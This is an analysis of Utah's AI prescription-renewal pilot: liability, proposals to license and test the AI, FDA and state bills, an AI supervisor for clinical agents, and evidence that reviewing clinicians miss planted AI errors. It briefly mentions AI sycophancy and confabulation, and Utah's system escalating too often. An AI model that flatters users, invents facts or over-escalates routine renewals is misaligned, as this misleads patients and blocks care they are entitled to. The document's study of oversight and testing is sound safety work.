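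Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not worked out whether the company behind an AI carries the legal responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". She considers most of the medicines in the pilot low risk, but warns that a limited permission for AI can quickly grow into a much larger one.

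In such a case, the named prescriber could say that they never saw the renewal and had followed an arrangement the state had approved. The company could reply that, under its terms, the renewal was the physician's practice of medicine. The patient could point to the agreement, which makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Private arbitration will probably delay an answer, because an arbitrator's award does not bind later courts.

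### Cursory approval

Supporters of the pilot reply that doctors often approve renewals with little thought. Doctronic told the state in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a similar point about covering clinicians and their queues of requests. If this is normal care, doctors required to approve each AI renewal could simply click to approve it without making their own assessment.

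The reply persuasively counters the idea that a doctor's approval always involves a reassessment. But the office conceded that national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited. It also noted that this way of working contributes to medication errors when patients move between providers. Those errors are a reason to improve human review, but they don't show that removing it would be harmless. Even a cursory check by a doctor who has the patient's chart may catch things that software without the chart cannot.

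A physician's signature can assign blame without making anyone safer. Suppose the AI approves 1,000 renewals and ten of them are unsafe. If a physician studies each case and stops six of the ten, four reach patients. If the physician approves the whole queue without reading it, all ten reach patients, as many as if there had been no physician, but a doctor is now responsible for approving each one. That may help an injured patient who wants to sue.

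The prospect of blame can still improve safety by making the doctor read more carefully, but only if the doctor has enough time and information to find the error and the freedom to refuse. A physician who must clear 60 renewals an hour has one minute for each eight-part assessment. More time would not help much if the crucial laboratory result is missing from the file. A doctor in that position can refuse many safe renewals for self-protection, which defeats the purpose of the service, or approve renewals and hope they are safe. The company can point to the doctor's signature when something goes wrong, which may weaken its incentive to fix the software.

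The American College of Physicians also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. The college concludes that AI should support clinicians' decisions and not replace them. But a physician who approves the AI's renewals is exposed to the same bias, so the more serious it is, the less protection the college's preferred arrangement offers.

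Utah could give injured patients someone to hold responsible without requiring a physician to approve every renewal. It could make Doctronic accept liability in its own name, without a cap tied to an undisclosed insurance limit, and require it to let those patients go to court. The case for approving every decision therefore depends mainly on how many unsafe renewals physicians stop.

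## The case for testing and licensing the AI itself

A newly licensed doctor does not need a colleague to approve every prescription. Medical boards rely instead on training, examinations, supervised practice and the threat of losing the licence. Some critics of Utah's pilot want a similar arrangement for AI, in which the system would have to prove its competence before treating patients and a regulator would monitor it afterwards. Clinicians might still review individual cases, but their review would no longer be the main protection.

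### Eric Bressman's criticism of Utah

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing in principle. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he accepts that renewing stable, long-term medicines is less risky than diagnosing disease. He objects that Utah gave software an authority that people earn through years of education, supervised training and standard examinations, without requiring anything comparable. He told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on renewals before launch, and that it was mostly taking the company's word. As of July, Doctronic's only publication about its technology was a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations. That study tested diagnosis, so it is weak evidence about renewals.

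Bressman compares the situation to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how much the quality of medical schools varied. States still issue medical licences, but their requirements are similar, and national bodies oversee them. He wants a central authority to do the same for AI by defining what an AI prescriber must be able to do and how to test it.

He argues that a board-style examination would not be enough, because models can excel at exam questions and still fail with real patients. He wants testers to look for confabulation (inventing facts), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), brittleness and unpredictable variation. For renewals, an actor could play a patient on sertraline who mentions a recent manic episode only when asked and insists that she is fine. Testers could also submit the same request 20 times with the facts in a different order,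 to see whether the decision changes.

Deliberate tests can provide more evidence about rare dangers than waiting for problems to appear. If one renewal request in 200 hides a serious danger, the first 250 requests would contain only one or two such cases on average. A tester could write 300 of them, and if the system handled them all correctly, the state could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangers like these. That result would cover only the dangers the testers had thought of, and real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly than an actor with a script.

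Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in April, when Bressman's article described the software as prescribing autonomously. Utah can fairly reply that phase one resembles a trainee's supervised practice. His criticism applies better to what comes after phase one, because Doctronic's signed agreement doesn't specify how often the AI must agree with physicians before that supervision ends.

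### Dividing the work between AI and clinicians

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol question the usual pairing of AI and doctor for another reason. In *Beyond Assistance*, a 2025 article about radiology, they argued that AI and doctors can work better on separate tasks than on the same one. The AI might prepare a case for the doctor to interpret, or the doctor might interpret it first and leave the report to the AI. A clinic could also give some cases entirely to the AI and others to doctors.

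For renewals, this last arrangement could let the AI handle hay-fever sprays while physicians handle blood thinners from the start. A physician would question the patient and decide without first seeing the AI's answer. Physicians would spend the same number of hours on fewer, riskier requests.

It is hard to decide who should sort the cases. If the AI keeps the requests it considers simple, those will include its worst mistakes. Doctronic's third phase has this weakness, since the AI will escalate the requests it finds doubtful and physicians will see only a small sample of the rest. A fixed formulary is safer in this respect because it applies no matter what the AI concludes about a patient, but a list of medicines cannot show that a particular patient's kidneys are failing. A system that handles some cases alone therefore has to pass a test of whether it hands over the right ones.

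### Utah's four ideas

The State of Utah has presented four "long-term regulatory hypotheses" to its medical board and asked for help in evaluating them:

- **Collaborative practice:** the AI works with a physician who oversees it.
- **Physician licensure:** the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, evaluates the AI's training. The state then monitors a "digital residency", and DOPL enforces the rules from then on.
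- **Clinical trials:** evidence comes from structured, monitored trials.
- **Lifecycle management:** oversight continues for as long as the model is in use, with checks for patient harm, bias and declining performance.

Only the licensure idea specifies which bodies would test the AI and act against it later. The trial and lifecycle ideas describe kinds of evidence but not who would collect it or who could suspend the system. Only collaborative practice gives physicians a definite role. The four ideas could be combined, with a trial providing the evidence for a licence and lifecycle checks determining whether the company keeps it. Utah has a practical reason to choose a common approach, because it told the board it had about 40 proposals for new pilots. Negotiating a separate contract and separate pass marks for each would be slow, and the results would be hard to compare.

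### ALEC's draft act and the Iowa bill

Two legislative texts go into much more detail and share many passages. One is the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model law that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) circulates for state legislators to copy. The other is the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (HSB 766). Perrone reports that many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

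Under both texts, the company that operates the AI holds the licence. A "supervised" licence requires a human clinician who can intervene, while a "fully autonomous" licence does not require a human for each case. Under either licence, the AI could prescribe any medicine within its approved scope except controlled substances. That scope could include diagnosing patients and starting treatment, which Doctronic's agreement does not allow. A company's first licence is provisional and normally lasts two years.

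| | Utah's licensure idea | ALEC's draft act | Iowa's HSB 766 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | FDA evaluates training; state monitors the residency | Company supplies data; director of the state licensing division judges them | Company supplies data; a new board of autonomous medical practice judges them |
| What the test covers | Not defined | Whether competence, accuracy and safety at least match those of a reasonably prudent clinician | Same standard |
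| Who can suspend | Presumably DOPL | Division director | The new board |
| Clinicians' role | Not defined | Physician as medical director; four of nine advisory seats | Physician as medical director; four of eleven board seats |
| Status | Under discussion | Draft submitted by a member | Introduced in 2026 |

The medical director oversees the AI's scope, safety protocols and escalation rules. Under both texts, the role does not count as practising medicine on each patient the AI treats. The regulator can require physicians to review a set number of decisions during the provisional period, much as Utah does. In ALEC's version that power ends with the provisional period, so no clinician would have to see individual cases under an autonomous licence. Iowa's board could also require physician review under a full licence.

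Bressman wants companies to prove that their systems are safe before they treat anyone, but these texts often put the burden of proof on the regulator. A rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs a two-thirds vote of the board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. The board has nine members in ALEC's version and eleven in Iowa's, so any four could block such a rule. If the regulator misses its deadline for deciding on an application, usually 90 days, the company need only swear that it meets the minimum requirements to receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days.

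Iowa's bill also has an exception that could defeat the purpose of the provisional period. If a physician attests that a consenting patient qualifies, for example because of several chronic conditions, a company may treat that patient despite the board's restrictions, including the requirement for physician review before a prescription is issued. The exception could therefore remove that review for some of the patients who most need it. ALEC's version lifts only limits on location and patient numbers.

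Licensing would give injured patients clearer insurance protection than they have with Doctronic, whose coverage limit is undisclosed. ALEC's draft suggests cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, and Iowa would require the same cover as for a human specialist. But both texts cap damages for pain and suffering while the licence is provisional, when the least is known about the system.

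Neither text appears to be in force. ALEC posts members' drafts before its task forces debate them, and it has not marked this one as official policy. HSB 766 is a study bill, which a committee considers before it receives a House file number. Iowa's current General Assembly ends in January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026) lists Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah as the states that had enacted healthcare AI sandboxes by June, with bills pending in seven more. Brad Sherman works for the Federation of State Medical Boards but was giving his own views.

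A federal bill would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, but it had not left committee when Bressman wrote in April. He takes the bill as a sign that current law may not allow AI prescribing.

### The FDA's position

States license doctors, and the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that federal law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation only if it makes its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. A system that sends renewals to a pharmacy without a physician's review would have difficulty meeting that condition. Bressman concludes from the FDA's guidance that Doctronic's software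 is a device.

The FDA had not commented publicly on the Utah pilot by April. In July, a spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Its fullest statement since then is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper changes no policy, sets no requirements and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. The FDA therefore has ideas about how to assess an AI prescriber but no settled rule.

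*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek FDA clearance, describes the agency's idea of rating each AI function by how independently it acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. In the paper's example, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. By the same logic, renewing an allergy spray would need less evidence than renewing apixaban, although both are on Doctronic's formulary.

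Testing would begin outside the clinic, on the complete product that patients will use. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including whether the system recognises emergencies, asks the right follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly for patients with poor kidney function and performs equally well for different groups. Escalating too often would count as a failure, as would escalating too rarely, although Utah has so far treated its system's excess caution as a good result.

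Clinical tests would follow, ranging from tests on old patient records to prospective trials. One option is shadow deployment, in which the AI's decisions are recorded but do not affect care. This would suit renewals well. Doctors would handle requests as usual, without seeing the AI's decisions, and researchers could compare the two sets before any patient depended on the software.

The FDA may be moving closer to Utah's approach in another way. Axios reports in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because studies before launch are expensive for companies with no revenue. Bressman's objection applies too, since monitoring may find a risk only after someone has been hurt.

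The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for how these devices perform. The law firm Covington (2026) thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away.

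The closest federal precedent is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Sherman describes it as an AI agent that adjusts insulin doses and orders laboratory tests within limits that clinicians set. This seems to conflict with the FDA's statement about chatbots, and with a report by MedTech Dive that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The likely explanation, according to Innolitics, is that a language model handles UpDoc's conversation with the patient while a fixed protocol determines the treatment. Clinicians control the doses by setting the protocol's rules in advance, and those rules are much easier to test than a language model's judgement.

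### An AI supervisor for clinical AI

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency, wants software to take over part of the supervision. Its ADVOCATE programme, announced on 13 January (AHA, 2026), is funding AI agents for patients with heart failure and a second AI system to monitor those agents once they are in use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, the agents are meant to do what a cardiologist could do over the phone, including increasing a medication. Doctronic, by contrast, is not allowed to change a dose.

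ARPA-H has chosen three companies, including UpDoc, to build the agents, and Stanford University to build the supervisor. Stanford's design has three stages. The first filters for unusual outputs, the second applies fixed rules, and the third is a slower auditing agent that investigates further and explains each finding. Human clinicians remain on the care team and take the cases the agents escalate.

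The programme could cost $62.7 million over four years. The agents' developers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the technology independently, and Kaiser Permanente plans shadow deployments and randomised trials. These steps are closer to what Bressman asks for than anything Utah required of Doctronic before launch.

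An AI supervisor could screen every decision, whereas Doctronic's physicians would review 5–10% of renewals in phase three. But it could miss the same errors as the system it monitors. If a patient's latest kidney test is missing from the record, an unsafe metformin renewal may look ordinary to both systems, and a filter for unusual outputs would let it through. The supervisor therefore needs its own test, and evaluators could mix known unsafe decisions into its workload and count how many it catches. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* states that there is no clear way yet to ensure that clinical AI agents work safely at scale.

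### Objections to licensing AI

The most immediate objection is that nobody has agreed on a test. The FDA has not decided whom the AI should match. Axios reports that the agency might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The choice could decide whether a renewal system passes. If the median doctor approves requests with little thought, an AI could match that doctor and still approve renewals that a careful panel would refuse. The "reasonably prudent" clinician standard in the ALEC and Iowa texts leaves the same question open.

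This is a good reason to delay issuing licences, but it supports Utah's plan less strongly, because Utah also needs some standard of competence before it can safely reduce physician review.

Models also change after approval. Many companies build on a general-purpose model from another firm, which may update it without asking them. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover that underlying model as well as the company's own product. A regulator could require the company to repeat the full test before each new version reaches patients. Repeating a test is much easier with software than with doctors, but this requirement works only if the supplier announces changes and lets the company keep using the old version during the retest.

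The two legislative texts handle this poorly. Both require companies to keep a copy of each version for two years so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. ALEC's draft exempts parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model, which may be the part that changed. Iowa's bill has no such exemption, so a company that rents its model might be unable to comply. Both texts also rely on annual performance reports, so a service that handled 1,000 renewals a month could issue 12,000 between reports.

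Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a licence, according to Sherman. The AMA has taken the same view of medical licences. ALEC and Iowa partly avoid this objection by licensing a company, although suspending the licence would then threaten only the company's revenue.

Suspension would at least be fast, since one order could stop the software for every patient in the state. It could also leave thousands of people without renewals on the same day, so a regulator might hesitate. Both texts require a plan for transferring patients' data if a company loses its licence, but neither requires anyone to take over the patients' prescriptions.

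## Whether reviewing clinicians catch AI errors

All three views of supervision depend on clinicians' review at some stage, which helps only if clinicians notice the AI's errors. In experiments where researchers plant errors in AI advice, doctors miss many of them. None of the main experiments used prescription renewals, so the share of renewal errors that clinicians would catch is still unknown.

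### Experiments with planted errors

The experiment most like pre-issuance review used messages to patients. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

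In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted responses containing four errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

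The sample was small, and no comparison group answered the same messages without AI, so some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even without an AI draft. Doctors may also check drafts more carefully in real work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. An edit shows that someone read the draft, but a doctor can soften a message's tone and still miss a wrong medicine in it.

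Training in AI does not solve the problem. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

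Doctors with the unaltered answers scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the faulty set scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That is an average over all six cases, so if the faulty set lowered scores only in the three cases that contained errors, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases.

The trial measured how much bad advice lowers a score, which is related to how often reviewers catch errors but is not the same. It also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes another simulation that did have an unaided baseline. Its 223 health professionals did much better with correct AI advice and significantly worse than their own baseline with incorrect advice. A reviewer who reads a wrong recommendation may therefore do worse than one who reads none.

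Clinicians catch some errors more easily than others. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. They evidently rejected it in the rest, a far better result than in Biro's simulation. The tracing was available for them to read, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. By that reasoning, a renewal reviewer should do fairly well with a duplicated medicine on the patient's list and badly with a patient who wrongly says that she feels fine.

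### Errors in working clinics

The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes during consultations at 16 primary care clinics. Most of the users were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians examined 1,469 of these consultations and found actively harmful recommendations in 115, most often an inappropriate medicine. The clinicians had fully adopted 25, partly adopted 42 and not acted on 48.

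The clinicians did not follow 42% of the harmful advice, a figure better read as an upper limit on how much they recognised as wrong. They made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all consultations, so they may have ignored some harmful advice along with everything else the model wrote.

Few of these errors were severe. The physicians rated 78 of the 115 as minor concerns, and follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. In another 118 consultations, the AI's advice led clinicians to remove a risk in their own notes. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a later trial of 9,691 patients, which found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that its researchers attributed to the AI. Errors can therefore get past a system's reviewers without leaving patients worse off overall. But 14 days is a short follow-up for a renewal,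 because a 90-day supply of the wrong medicine can cause harm later.

Doctors who see the patient themselves may also rely less on the software. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, and could barely distinguish those notes from the notes of physicians who had worked without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, the physicians in the trial spoke with each patient themselves, while a Doctronic reviewer normally has only the AI's conversation with the patient.

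### The g-AMIE study

Google tested a workflow much closer to Utah's, in which an AI interviews the patient and a doctor decides afterwards. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called g-AMIE, which interviews the patient by text in three stages. It first takes a general history, then asks questions that help to distinguish between the likely diagnoses, and finally summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it.

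A second AI component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any reply that contains a diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient. When the interview ends, the system writes a clinical note and drafts a message with a diagnosis and next steps. The supervising doctor reads both along with the full transcript, edits them if necessary, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

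Actors played the patients in 60 scripted scenarios, performing each one with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career doctors, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians followed the same rules as the AI, so they also had to withhold advice and write up the case for a supervisor. The 20 supervising doctors did not know whether a person or an AI had done the interview. Another 19 doctors then rated the results.

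g-AMIE did better than either group of clinicians. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the early-career doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Supervisors accepted its message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios.

The supervision did less well. The independent raters approved of the supervisor's decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and thought the supervisor had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43%. Edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and reduced it in 22%. Supervisors' edits to the early-career doctors' cases improved the diagnosis in 20%. Supervisors apparently helped more when the original work was weaker, although Vedadi and colleagues warn that this could be a statistical effect, since poor first results have more room to improve.

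The researchers found that supervisors could reliably correct one kind of error, wrong details from the interview, probably because the transcript was on the same screen as the note. g-AMIE sometimes made these errors, about as often as the clinicians did. In one case, it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier Google study. This comparison is approximate because it spans two separate studies. Most renewals also don't involve a full consultation. If a covering doctor now spends a minute on a renewal request, a review as thorough as g-AMIE's would take longer than handling the request without AI.

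The study cannot show how often supervisors catch AI errors, because the researchers planted none. The patients were actors following a script, whereas real patients forget things. The supervisors had no special training, and several felt that the software gave them too little freedom to contact the patient or escalate care. Supervisors and raters may also have disagreed about what makes a good note, which would make useful edits look pointless. Still, conditions favoured review, because the supervisors were experienced doctors who had a full transcript and were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Even then, their approval added little to the quality of the AI's diagnoses.

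### Warnings about medicines

A renewal system can help its reviewer by flagging a possible interaction or an overdue test. Prescribing software has long produced such warnings, and doctors often override them. *Improving Rural Medication Safety with AI* (2026) includes a 2019 study by Segal and colleagues of a system in Israel that flagged unusual prescriptions. The system raised alerts on only 0.4% of orders. Of these alerts, 85% were clinically valid but 43% led to a change in the order, so at least 42% were valid but did not change the order.

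Some of those 42 decisions were probably reasonable, because a doctor can accept a known interaction and monitor the patient. But this system rarely interrupted anyone. Doctors get more used to dismissing warnings when software raises more alerts and fewer of them are valid. Utah describes Doctronic's system as overcautious, and if its notes to reviewers are equally cautious, reviewers may have to read many trivial warnings before they reach an important one.

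*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall. Doctors can therefore make mistakes by following incorrect warnings as well as by dismissing correct ones.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician checked an AI's reviews of 277 British patients' medicines. The AI flagged all 206 patients who, in the clinician's judgement, needed some intervention, but it correctly identified all of a patient's problems in only 59% of those cases. The researchers treated the clinician's judgement as the right answer, so any problem that both the AI and the clinician missed would not have been counted.

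*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. For example, the software and the doctor can both overlook a slow decline in kidney function. Reviewers could catch most of the AI's errors on average and still not make patients safer in cases like this.

### Rare errors and the patients they reach

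Researchers put many errors into these experiments so that they have something to measure. Four of Biro's 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, as were half of the cases in Qazi's faulty set. Unsafe approvals should be much rarer in a working renewal service. If 1% of approvals are unsafe, a doctor who reviews 50 a day will see one about every two days. If one in 1,000 is unsafe, the doctor will see one about every four working weeks.

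People find it hard to stay alert for something they almost never see. Biro and colleagues wrote that the mostly correct drafts in their study "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a gradual loss of attention. They did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so this remains their interpretation. If they are right, reviewers in a real queue will catch fewer errors than doctors in a simulation.

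The table shows how much the catch rate matters, using the earlier example of 1,000 approved renewals, ten of them unsafe. It gives the average results if doctors catch one third of the errors, as Biro's did, or two thirds, which is a more hopeful assumption.

| Form of review | Reviewers catch one third | Reviewers catch two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-issuance review of all 1,000 | 6.7 unsafe approvals reach patients | 3.3 reach patients |
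| Retrospective review of all 1,000 | 10 reach patients; reviewers find 3.3 afterwards | 10 reach patients; reviewers find 6.7 afterwards |
| Sampling review of 5% | 10 reach patients; reviewers find 0.17 afterwards | 10 reach patients; reviewers find 0.33 afterwards |

In pre-issuance review, doubling the catch rate halves the number of unsafe approvals that reach patients. When reviewers check only a 5% sample, doubling the catch rate makes almost no difference, because they never see most of the unsafe approvals.

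At two minutes per case, 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours. Reviewers who catch one third of unsafe approvals spend ten hours for each one they stop, and those who catch two thirds spend five. That time may be well spent if the error would have caused a major bleed, but not if it would have caused a mild rash.

Reviewers will also refuse some safe renewals. If they wrongly refuse only 2% of the 990 safe ones, about 20 patients have to wait for their medicine, while the same review protects three to seven. Telling reviewers to be stricter could raise both numbers.

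### Loss of skill

Reviewers' own judgement may weaken if they spend years checking an AI's work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study of how often doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) when they worked without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% before routine AI use to 22.4% afterwards.

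Sánchez treats this as a preliminary sign because a single before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. For example, the later patients might have had fewer adenomas.

A newer trial in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The inexperienced doctors improved while using AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from their results beforehand.

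The Norwegian trial is the stronger of the two on this question because it followed the same doctors throughout and adjusted for differences between patients. But it was small, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. It also counted polyps by size, while the earlier study counted adenomas. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether AI erodes this skill.

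Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging a renewal. Skill loss is a larger concern for the medical organisations' proposal than for Utah's early phases, because a permanent approval requirement could keep some doctors reviewing AI decisions for years. Skill loss could also affect doctors who take escalated cases, because they would see the hardest patients after losing much of their practice with ordinary ones.

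### Designs that could improve detection

A clinic could make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. For a renewal, the doctor would read the interview and the medicines list, approve or refuse the request, and then see the AI's recommendation. Studies disagree on whether this order helps. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's advice second. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it first, because they rarely revised their own initial judgements.

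Kim and colleagues tested when to show the AI's opinion to 50 pharmacists, who checked whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. In one version the opinion was always visible. In the other it appeared only if it conflicted with the pharmacist's decision. When the AI wrongly objected to a correct decision, the pharmacists' trust in it fell more than when they had seen the same mistake from the start. The paper reports trust but not how many wrong pills the pharmacists caught. The result suggests that reviewers who lose trust after several false objections may dismiss a later one that is correct.

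Another trial, by Everett and colleagues, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both improved doctors' diagnoses over conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Changing the order of advice is therefore not a dependable remedy. Requiring reviewers to form an opinion before seeing the AI's would at least prevent them from approving a whole queue without forming one, but it would take more time.

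Better evidence supports warning reviewers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) followed up the team's first trial. In it, 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

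This is a useful gain from an inexpensive addition, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the general figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three share the first model's blind spot, the reviewer sees a green light beside an unsafe renewal.

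Adding explanations is less promising. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. A fluent explanation of why a renewal is safe could persuade the reviewer without providing anything to check.

A short list of facts may work better, especially for showing what information is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in clinical notes. They were good at finding false statements but close to chance at finding omissions. They found omissions better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The best version caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. The tests involved software, not doctors, but a renewal form could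 apply the same idea by showing a doctor lines such as "kidney test in the past year: none found".

Caseload limits are an obvious safeguard against rushed approval, but having more time does not ensure that doctors catch AI errors. Faulty advice misled the doctors in Qazi's first trial even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. None of the trials with planted errors varied the number of cases doctors had to review per hour, so their results cannot show what the limit should be. The trials used planted errors only to measure doctors' performance and did not test whether planting them regularly keeps reviewers alert.

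A reviewer who catches an error still has to deal with it properly. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI systems responded to feedback after their first mistake in a hospital case. A bare rejection, which only told the AI to reconsider, fixed 25% of the errors. A correction that gave the problem, the right action and the reason fixed 74%. But the revised answers contained new and potentially unsafe elements after 30% of those corrections, compared with 20% of the bare rejections. If Doctronic's reviewer sends a case back to the AI, someone therefore has to check the whole revised decision, including the parts that were right the first time. It would be simpler for the physician to take over the case.

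### Auditing working reviewers with planted errors

Utah could measure how often its reviewing physicians catch AI errors by adding test cases to their normal queue. An auditor would take a real renewal request, remove the patient's identity and change one fact so that approval became unsafe. For example, the auditor might add a recent test showing poor kidney function to the request of a patient on metformin. The case would go into the queue with the AI's recommendation to approve it. Reviewers would know that the queue contained test cases but not which ones, and the software would block every test prescription before it reached a pharmacy.

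A different physician would need to review an unaltered version of each faulty case, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. The auditor should also report the results by type of error, since an overall detection rate of two thirds could mean that physicians spotted every wrong dose and missed every sign of mania.

About 100 planted cases would measure the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. If only one case in 100 is planted, reaching that number takes 10,000 reviews, more than four times the 2,250 prescriptions that Doctronic's first phase might require. Planting 5% would produce about 110 test cases in that phase, but reviewers would see errors more often than they normally do and might pay closer attention. The auditor could vary the share of planted cases from month to month to see whether detection falls as errors become rarer.

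The same cases could also go to doctors who handle renewals without AI. If both groups missed the same number, the AI's recommendation would not be the cause of the misses, and Utah would have a fair measure of ordinary care. To test the competing designs on actual renewals, the auditor could randomly assign reviewers in the pilot to see the AI's answer first or last, to use a fact list, or to work with a smaller caseload.

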